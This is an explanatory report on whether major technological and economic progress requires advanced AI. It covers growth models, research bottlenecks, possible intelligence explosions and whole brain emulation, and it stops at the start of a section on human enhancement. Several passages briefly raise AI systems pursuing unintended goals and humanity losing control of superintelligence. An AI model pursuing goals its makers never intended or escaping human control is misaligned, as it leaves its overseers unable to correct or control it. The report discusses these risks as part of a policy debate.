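# Whether major technological progress requires advanced AI, and what the answer means for AI risk arguments

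## What does the claim say, and where does it enter arguments about AI risk?

Some people hold that large further gains in wealth, medicine and science can come only from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. Others expect human researchers, with better institutions and more modest software, to achieve the same gains, though perhaps later. The disagreement matters for policy because advanced AI may be dangerous. It may pursue goals that its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Partly for this reason, many people argue that developers should slow, restrict or withhold advanced AI until someone can show that it is safe. How much the world would give up by accepting this case for caution depends partly on what it could achieve in the meantime without advanced AI.

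### The terms

Transformative progress is economic or scientific change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters often measure it as a tenfold rise in the rate of growth. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as anything above 30% a year, and Ajeya Cotra set the threshold for "transformative AI" at 20 to 30%. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Growth has risen tenfold before, but slowly. In the data Davidson uses, it first passed 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A cure for most cancers would change a great many lives but might barely affect the growth rate, so growth alone is not enough to judge scientific change.

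From here on, "advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work and can pursue long tasks on its own. The closest familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. That definition leaves out autonomy. A system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, without a person directing each step, is called an agent, and it raises different worries from a system that only answers questions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligent system must be more capable than large organisations of people.

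Tool AI, by contrast, does bounded tasks under human direction, because it lacks generality, autonomy or both. Narrow AI is tool AI for a single domain. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is the usual example.

These definitions cover a system's abilities but not its effects on the world. Some of the literature defines AI by its effects instead. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that labels such as *human-level AI* imply that most of the concern belongs to systems that resemble people or have very general abilities, and that some scholars therefore prefer the term "transformative AI", which covers any AI with large enough effects. This term has the merit of including fairly specialised systems, which might also upend an economy. But it makes one of the claims at issue true by definition. If "transformative AI" means AI that transforms the world,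 then of course transformative AI would transform the world, and this obscures the real question of whether machines with particular abilities would do so.

### Three claims inside one word

Suppose a traveller has to catch a train. She can reach the station in 25 minutes by taxi, 50 minutes by bus, or about two and a half hours on foot. The taxi is sufficient to get her there, but whether it is necessary depends on when the train leaves. If it leaves in three hours, she can walk. If it leaves in an hour, she can still take the bus, but if it leaves in half an hour, she needs the taxi. Whenever the train leaves, the taxi has an advantage over the bus because it is faster.

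People make three claims about AI and progress, often together. The sufficiency claim is that building and using advanced AI would bring transformative progress. The necessity claim is that the world cannot have transformative progress within some relevant period without advanced AI. The advantage claim is that advanced AI would bring more progress than the alternatives, or bring it faster or more cheaply, though the alternatives may still work.

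"Progress requires advanced AI" can therefore mean at least three things. The strongest version is that transformative progress will never come without advanced AI. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why the next change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would require AI, when people carried out the last one without computers. The second version is that transformative progress will not come this century without advanced AI. This claim rests on forecasts, some of which are pessimistic. Davidson, for example, finds it highly plausible that growth will stagnate as the number of researchers grows more slowly. The weakest version is that progress will come more slowly without AI, which is the same as the advantage claim.

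The mildest reading, that progress would come more slowly without advanced AI, is easy to accept, and its importance depends on the length of the delay. Delays of five years and three hundred years both count as "more slowly", but for anyone alive today the longer one is equivalent to never. The relevant period therefore differs from person to person. A seventy-year-old patient and a planner who thinks in centuries may agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether progress "requires" AI.

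Whether advanced AI is necessary for major technological progress is also a separate question from whether it is sufficient. Someone may think it necessary but not sufficient, because new medicines would still need clinical trials and new factories would still need power and permits. Others doubt that it would be enough to transform anything. Genewein and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind, allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and they warn that even superintelligence would not be omnipotent or certain to cure ageing.

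The words "and used" in the sufficiency claim carry weight too. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, namely the point at which a system can do the work, the point at which firms deploy it, and the point at which society changes. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those researchers put 69 years between two events that casual talk treats as one. (The wording of such questions moves the answers by a decade or more, so the exact gap deserves little trust.)

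### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

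The remark about the last invention is a sufficiency claim. After this machine, people would not need to invent anything else, because it would do the inventing. The remark leaves open whether people could have made the later inventions themselves, given time. Good also made a necessity claim, but it was about survival rather than progress. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The paper therefore already combines the promise of progress, a condition about control, and the idea that humanity must not wait.

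Half a century later Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to make the risks of AI a priority for its grants. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the coming of farming or of industry. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which a system satisfies in any of three ways:

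- It can do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

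The surveillance example shows that a transformation in Karnofsky's sense need not be progress. His definition also includes systems well short of general intelligence. For example, he imagined AI that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments, but lacked many other human abilities. It would still speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did.

Karnofsky did not claim that only AI could do such things, and his argument mixes sufficiency with advantage. The same essay lists other developments that might be transformative, including a much deeper command of human biology, very cheap and clean energy, and radically better manufacturing. He singled out AI because most of the others did not seem to him much more likely within twenty years, whereas he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance in that time, with many reservations. He added that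 unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress in almost all the others.

Karnofsky later described a mechanism in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a 2021 blog post. He introduced PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which is a system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Computers already help with research, but in his account progress is still limited by the supply of human minds, which grows only as fast as the population. PASTA would remove this limit because its systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. Some of their ideas would be for making more and better PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas.

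Karnofsky stresses that PASTA might be narrower than AGI. It would not be tool AI, though, since it would work without people at every stage of research. The definition also doesn't specify how large the speed-up would be. The claim that it would be explosive is a further one, which depends on the feedback loop between AI copies and ideas.

Karnofsky's argument needs the premises that automating research would bring an explosion in science and technology, and that people may well build systems capable of this in this century (he thinks it more likely than not). To conclude that AI calls for concern as well as excitement, it also needs the possibility that these systems acquire objectives of their own. The argument does not require that progress would stall without AI. Karnofsky names three kinds of mind that could relieve the shortage: more humans, "digital people" (human minds that run as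 software) and advanced AIs. If one of the other two would also work, his premises about AI are no weaker. Showing that AI would not be enough to bring the explosion would weaken his argument far more. If the pace of science depends mainly on slow experiments or on regulators, a great many extra minds might add rather little.

### Where progress enters the debate over risk

Progress appears in arguments about AI risk in four places, and the arguments use it for different purposes.

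The claim enters partly through the question of why AI matters at all, where the progress AI promises is used to gauge how powerful it would be. Karnofsky's case for spending money and staff time on AI risk began with the size of the possible effects. Systems that could remake the economy could also do great damage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, reports that those who fear extinction expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently.

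The claim also enters arguments about why anyone would build something so hazardous. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", citing its "incredible economic and military value". Advocates of caution often appeal to progress as a motive, because a strong motive suggests that developers will not hold back unless someone makes them. Amodei concluded instead that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Quartz, reporting on the same essay, concluded that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow down. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought in which the military motive is stronger still, because whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first gains overwhelming power over everyone else.

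Progress also enters arguments about AI risk as a reason against delay. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that most people underestimate how radical the benefits of AI could be. He presented the essay partly as an explanation of why he works on the risks, which he sees as the only thing standing in the way of a good future. If the benefits are that large, each year of delay is a year without them, in which people die of diseases that AI might have cured. These deaths are part of the background risk, the chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, which continues during any delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to work out how long a delay would be justified despite these losses.

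Lastly, the claim enters arguments about protecting humanity. Pandemics and wars threaten us whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, and some people think that only advanced AI could bring such dangers under control. Good's opening sentence is an early and extreme version of this view. Here the progress in question is in defence, and "requires" is meant strictly. If Good's sentence is right, humanity will not survive without the machine.

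People who urge caution rely mainly on the power of AI and the motive to build it, while their opponents rely mainly on what would be lost by waiting and the need for protection. There are exceptions, such as Amodei's use of the motive, but this division explains why an attack on the necessity claim can help either side. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an example of such an attack supporting caution. Its author recalls arguing in 2023 that an amazing future does not need AGI, because specialised tools like AlphaFold could bring almost everything that AGI could and are unlikely to become uncontrollable. On that view, the world would lose little by not building AGI.

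The same premise can also be used to argue against caution. If people can make major technological advances by other means, advanced AI may look like one useful technology among several, less significant than its critics fear and less tempting to those who might race to build it. The case for restricting it may then seem less urgent. Someone who drew both inferences would conclude that a long pause in AI development would sacrifice little but was also not much needed.

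## How fast can the economy and science advance with and without AI researchers?

Economists usually trace long-run growth to new ideas, such as better crops, engines and medicines. Unlike a machine or a plot of land, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. Growth therefore depends on how many people are looking for ideas and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The standard model combines these two factors in one equation, which economists can use to estimate roughly how far human researchers could get alone and what would change if machines did their work.

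### How research effort turns into growth

Let A stand for the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from a given quantity of labour and machinery. Let S stand for research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers. In the model,

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if it is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given research effort to an eighth.

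Growth stays steady only if extra effort exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If S grows at a rate n, then S^λ grows at λn. If A grows at a rate g, then A^β grows at βg. The growth rate of A is constant when these two are equal, so

long-run growth rate of A = λn / β

This formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. If a country has a very large but fixed research workforce, its growth will slow towards zero without ever reaching it.

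Suppose that β is 3, λ is 1 and technology is now improving by 1.3% a year. (Once firms have added the machinery that better technology makes worthwhile, output per person grows by nearly 2% a year. Davidson notes that it has grown by 2% a year in the richest countries for about 150 years.) Keeping up that pace requires research effort to grow by 3.9% a year, doubling about every 18 years. Technology would then double in 53 years and reach 3.7 times its present level after a century. If research effort stayed constant instead, technology after t years would be (1 + 0.039t)^(1/3) times its present level. It would take about 180 years to double. After a century it would be at about 1.7 times its present level and growing by less than 0.3% a year.

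The value of 3 for β comes from data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, where Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth with research effort for individual products, firms and industries, and for the United States as a whole. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate in each case by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Computer chips are their best-known case. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling at the pace known as Moore's Law, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the whole US economy, they found that research productivity halves every 13 years. Their estimates put λ/β at about 0.32, so if λ is 1, β is close to 3.

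Research productivity can also fall for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of ideas. According to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. In the model, this can only mean that researchers became less efficient. But paperwork or badly chosen projects would also make them less efficient, and people could fix those problems without AI.

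### What happens when the number of researchers stops growing

Research effort has grown because populations grew and a larger share of people went into research. Both sources of growth are limited. In the example, effort has to grow about 49-fold over a century to keep technology improving at 1.3% a year. If its workforce stayed the same size, a country that employs 1% of its workers in research today would need to employ about half of them in research by the end of that century.

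The research workforce may even shrink. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, uses models of this kind to work out what happens when people have too few children to replace themselves. Living standards stop rising and settle at a fixed level while the population slowly dwindles. If the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, for example, all future ideas add up to a finite amount, and technology never rises above 1.7 times its present level.

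That ceiling is not a forecast, because many talented people in poorer countries have no chance to do research, and drawing them in could raise research effort for decades even as the world's population levelled off. But Davidson's warning about stagnation rests on the same mechanism. He points out that over the past 80 years the number of researchers grew exponentially, while output per person kept growing at the same rate.

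### When output can buy researchers

For most of history, richer societies produced more researchers because they produced more people. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported a larger population, and a larger population had more ideas. He argues that this loop is why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. The loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900.

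Firms cannot manufacture human scientists, but they can buy chips and run AI systems on them. If those systems could do research, they could restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Whether growth would accelerate depends on how strong this feedback is, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives how strong it must be.

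Suppose that machines can do everything workers and researchers do, and that output is

Y = A × K^α

where K is the stock of machines, including AI systems doing the work of people, and α (alpha) measures how well output keeps up as machines multiply. If α is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Now let the economy put 1% more into both production and research. The extra machines raise output by α%. The extra research eventually raises A by λ/β%, because A^β has to keep pace with S^λ. Altogether output rises by (α + λ/β)%. If this sum is greater than 1, the economy gets back proportionally more than it put in, and when it reinvests the proceeds, the next gain is larger still. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

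α + λ/β > 1

With the estimate of 0.32 for λ/β, any α above 0.68 satisfies Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. There is a simple argument that α should be close to 1, since building an exact copy of every farm and factory, with machines to run them, ought to double output. Scarce land, energy or minerals would lower α, but it could be well below 1 and still meet the condition.

The same sum shows why the world has not had this kind of growth lately, and why AI scientists alone might not cause it. In an economy where people do most of the work, α is only about 0.3. If AI took over research but people still did all the other work, the sum would be about 0.62, and each round of reinvestment would yield less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed many such models, similarly find that automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically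 by itself. They conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

Above the threshold, growth is faster than exponential. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles in size. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes 10, the third takes 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Infinite output is impossible, so some limit that the model leaves out must take hold first. The important question is how fast the economy will be growing by then.

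Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a case in which technology stands still and the economy grows only by building more digital workers and more equipment for them to use. Growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, they estimated from hardware prices at the time that an equivalent machine would cost about $15,000. At that price, investing 20% of output would be enough, which is in line with historical saving rates in Western countries. This result is very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. If a digital worker needed ten times as much computation and cost $150,000, the economy would have to invest all its output.

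They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but caution against confidence in that figure. They report that Davidson gave a 30% chance, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates are far higher than economists' usual ones. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson examined, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But nobody asked them directly about explosive growth or reminded them that growth had sped up before, and they rated their own expertise on the question at only about 6 out of 10.

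### How far to trust the growth equations

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, was an early reply to both reports. It compares their reasoning to the joke about an economist on a desert island who opens his tins by assuming a can-opener. In the simplest models of this type, growth can continue for ever if α is exactly 1, but if α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns make growth fade.

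This criticism works better against the simplest models than against Erdil and Besiroglu's version, which requires only that α + λ/β exceed 1. A wide range of values for α meets that condition if λ/β stays near 0.32. The essay makes a better point when it predicts that the return on research will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If λ/β fell to 0.1, α would have to exceed 0.9, and modest shortages of land or energy could stop the acceleration. Bloom and colleagues estimated the return from an economy whose research effort was doubling every decade or two, and it's hard to know whether their estimate would hold if effort doubled every few months.

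The essay also argues that gains in one industry may not add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza will eventually run out of people who want more, and what it has learned may not help anyone make hamburgers. This objection has some merit, although AI that could do any job could make hamburgers too. A related objection is that people have limited time to consume. That would limit growth in what households buy, but governments and firms can spend almost without limit on laboratories, armies or spacecraft, all of which count towards output.

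The Foundation for American Innovation still expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but it does not expect growth to reach 30% a year and stay there.

### Bottlenecks

A more basic difficulty is that research and production consist of many different steps, and AI may speed up some of them far more than others. Consider a research project that takes 100 weeks, with each step waiting for the one before. If AI makes 90 weeks of the work instantaneous, the project takes 10 weeks and runs ten times faster. If AI does the same for only 50 weeks, the project takes 50 weeks and runs twice as fast. In general, when a share f of the time disappears, the speed rises by a factor of

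1 / (1 − f)

An AI a million times cleverer could not improve on these figures unless it also shortened the remaining steps. Making the work a hundred times faster requires removing 99 of the 100 weeks.

A more capable AI system might shorten the last 10 weeks if scientists spend them choosing which result to pursue, because it could take over the choice. If the time goes to waiting for cells to grow or for patients to respond to a drug, intelligence helps only by finding a way to avoid the wait. AI could still run many projects at once, but it would need enough laboratories and patients for all of them. People who expect AI to be a "normal technology", with effects that take decades to arrive, base their argument on such delays.

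Economists call such steps weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

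Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this idea. Their model depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They set it below one, so that every task is essential. With an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for the research project. If machines provide unlimited amounts of 90% of the tasks while the rest stay as they were, output rises tenfold. If they provide unlimited amounts of an input that makes up 2% of the economy, output rises by about 2%. (The gains are larger if the people whose tasks disappear can help with the tasks that remain.)

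A study of the US economy over about 70 years found that most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. It estimates that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This estimate is uncertain because the study is preliminary and identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step it calls "heroic". If the estimate is roughly right, stopping all further automation would greatly reduce productivity growth. Stopping only advanced AI is a different matter, because the past gains came from machines such as combine harvesters, welding robots and office software.

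They then simulated two futures. In one, automation continues at its past pace and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and for years before that it accelerates surprisingly little.

The two futures differ mainly in how quickly people can automate the remaining tasks, and critics also disagree with Jones and Tonetti about this speed. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, expects at least 30% by then because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Estimates for the nearer future are lower but also vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate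 that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's essay to imply small effects for at least a decade or two, even if AI itself keeps improving rapidly.

Weak links can delay growth without delaying the dangers of AI in the same way. Jones points out that a chain needs every link to hold, so damaging one link is enough to break it. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might do little for growth but still help a criminal hack the financial system. If so, serious harm could come well before transformative progress.

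### Could AI research take off before the rest of the economy?

AI research may have fewer bottlenecks than medicine, since much of it takes place inside computers. It also has a shorter feedback loop. Better AI software allows the same chips to do more research, so progress adds to research effort directly, without having to enlarge the whole economy first. If A now stands for the quality of AI software, and research effort rises in proportion to it, the growth equation becomes

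growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress then accelerates without more chips or people if λ is greater than β. For the economy as a whole, λ is only about a third of β, but ideas in software may not get harder to find as quickly.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives two slower loops higher chances, 65% for the one in which AI designs better chips and 80% for the one in which AI helps to produce more of them. These figures are Forethought's judgments, based on mathematical work that was still to come.

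*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years.

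This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes only after nearly every task is automated. In the network model, progress in software can help the sectors where ideas are hardest to find, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the slowest tasks hold back all the others. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads quickly enough. But whether it will is the main dispute, so the six-year figure shows what would follow from fast automation and is weak evidence that fast automation will occur.

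Other recent papers describe what could stop the software loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points to shortages of computing power for experiments and data for training, because a million AI researchers with no spare chips would have few ways to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which quantity can always replace quality. In such a model, enough first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. Running copies that need less computing power increases only the amount of research per unit.

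Accelerating AI progress need not end in an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Even after an intelligence explosion, firms would still have to put the better AI to use before anyone's standard of living improved.

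### How much automation is enough?

The two simplest calculations above, for idea production and for bottlenecks, can be combined. Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant, and AI makes some share of their work instantaneous tomorrow but never takes over any more of it. With β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth of 1.3%, the results are as follows.

| Share of research work made instantaneous | Speed of research | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) |
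|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2× | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10× | 3.4 |
| 99% | 100× | 7.3 |

In the 90% row, where AI does nine-tenths of the research work and people do the rest, technology improves 3.4-fold in a century. That is almost as much as the 3.7-fold gain from a research workforce that grows 49 times larger. AI could therefore make up for nearly all the growth lost if the population stagnated.

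It would not start a new Industrial Revolution, however. Technology would at first improve by 13% a year, ten times the old rate. But faster research uses up the easier ideas faster, so that rate would halve in under three years and fall below 3% within ten. To keep growth at 13%, research effort would have to grow by nearly half every year, which no human population can sustain, however good its schools and institutions are.

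If "transformative progress" means a lasting tenfold rise in growth, the model supports a form of the necessity claim. Such growth requires researchers whose numbers can grow along with output, though these could be AI systems or, say, human brains emulated on computers. If the phrase means reaching a particular level of technology, the claim is much weaker. Even if the number of human researchers never grew, they would still double today's level, though it would take them about 180 years. A cure for a single disease may depend on a handful of discoveries, and an equation about the average difficulty of ideas barely helps predict when those will come.

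Advanced AI as defined earlier covers only intellectual work, but the sufficiency claim also depends on physical work. The condition for explosive growth requires machines to lay pipes, harvest crops and build the next generation of machines. Advanced AI might design robots for this work, and governments might allow firms to use them, but both steps take time. Erdil and Besiroglu count regulation among the more credible obstacles to explosive growth, though they doubt that regulation would last without worldwide coordination.

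## Could brain emulation, human enhancement or better institutions do the work instead?

There are at least three ways to increase research effort without training advanced AI. Engineers could run copies of human brains on computers, parents could have cleverer children, or governments could make better use of the scientists and potential scientists already alive.

### Running human brains on computers

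Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and building a software model that works the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard roadmap, distinguishes this from simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain that memory, if the writer still had it.

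Engineers could, in principle, emulate a brain without understanding intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom think it would be enough to know the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment.

A working brain emulation could add enormously to research effort because people could copy it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson uses standard economics to argue that copies would compete for jobs until wages fell to subsistence, that some would think up to a thousand times faster than people, and that the economy might double every month.

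The monthly figure is based on past jumps in growth. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes ages of foraging, farming and industry, each with steady growth until a sudden jump to growth over a hundred times faster. In a 2008 essay quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson put the next jump at 60- to 250-fold and concluded that an economy that doubles every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.) Two past jumps are weak evidence, and in Davidson's data growth took some 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%, which does not look sudden. The economic mechanism gives better support for faster growth. If firms can copy skilled workers cheaply, and robots can do the physical work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories can build computers, which would meet the condition for accelerating growth.

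### How far away is a human emulation?

In 2008, the lack of computing power looked like a serious obstacle to brain emulation. A model that tracks the electrical behaviour of every part of every neuron would need about 10^22 calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million dollars would buy that much computing power by 2033 or 2068, depending on which trend in hardware prices they used. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough. If an emulation had to track single molecules, the same method gave dates of 2111 or later.

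Data now look like a greater problem than computing power. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that in 2024 a Chinese team simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The largest complete wiring diagram by number of neurons, published in September 2026, is of a male fruit fly with about 166,000. A human brain has some 500,000 times as many, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes modelling the human brain as "out of reach".

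Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. The first worm diagram, in the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on fish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price must fall to one cent per neuron to bring a human map down to about $1 billion.

A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how the neurons behave, so scientists have to record that in a living animal. Nobody has recorded every neuron firing in the brain of any species. Even for *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes.

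For research, the worst gap in brain emulation may be learning. Connections between neurons strengthen and weaken over hours and days, and scientists understand these changes much less well than how neurons pass on signals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, notes that most demonstrations so far leave these changes out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but an emulated chemist who forgot each experiment before starting the next would add little to research.

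Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a brain has been successfully emulated. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly, which one of its representatives described as an "upload". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), however, calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". In reply, neuroscientists at the University of Washington joined a model of a worm's brain to a model of a fly's body in *The digital sphinx*, and got it to walk by training the software that connected the two. They suspect that a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's brain, although a reviewer complained that they had not tried one.

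Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human emulation could cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data on many brains. The economy Hanson describes depends on copies of particular skilled workers, and a generic emulation might need to be educated before it could do their jobs.

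Early emulations would also be expensive to run. The 2026 memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At roughly $25,000 a chip, 20,000 chips would cost $500 million. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, explosive growth at ordinary rates of investment required digital workers that cost about $15,000 each. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that memory became ten times cheaper every 4.8 years. At that rate, the gap would close in about 22 years, roughly when Schons expects the first human emulation. But memory prices have fallen more slowly since 2008, so the first emulations may be too expensive to make much difference.

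### Does an emulated person count as advanced AI?

An emulated person who could do a scientist's job would match people at intellectual work and pursue long tasks alone, which meets this report's definition of advanced AI. In his Overcoming Bias post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson describes emulations as a form of "human level artificial intelligence". On this reading, emulation is one way of building advanced AI rather than an alternative to it. Karnofsky, by contrast, lists digital people separately from AI.

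Whether brain emulation is better classified as a form of AI or as an alternative to it depends on what one is worried about. Misalignment is a danger because developers train a system without knowing exactly what goals it will end up with. An emulation would start with human values, so some people expect it to be safer. Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the motives for the research, and it was Schons's main reason for taking up the subject, though he has become less sure of it as AI has advanced. But a million fast copies of an obedient engineer would be about as alarming as a million AI systems to someone who worries mainly about sudden mass unemployment or about one group gaining overwhelming power.

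The safety argument also depends on an accurate copy. The 2026 memo suggests that slightly wrong rules for learning might affect an emulation much as years of drug use affect a person, leaving someone recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly if given enough power. Partial success could also help people build less familiar kinds of AI, since Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results to be useful in AI. The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, though a programme costing tens of billions might have a larger effect.

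Hanson expected emulations to arrive within roughly a century, before AI built by the usual methods, which he thought would take centuries. That order now looks wrong. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and thinks human emulation would take at least another year or so after that, even with a superintelligence's help. If so, emulation is more likely to be a product of advanced AI than a substitute for it.

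### Making people cleverer

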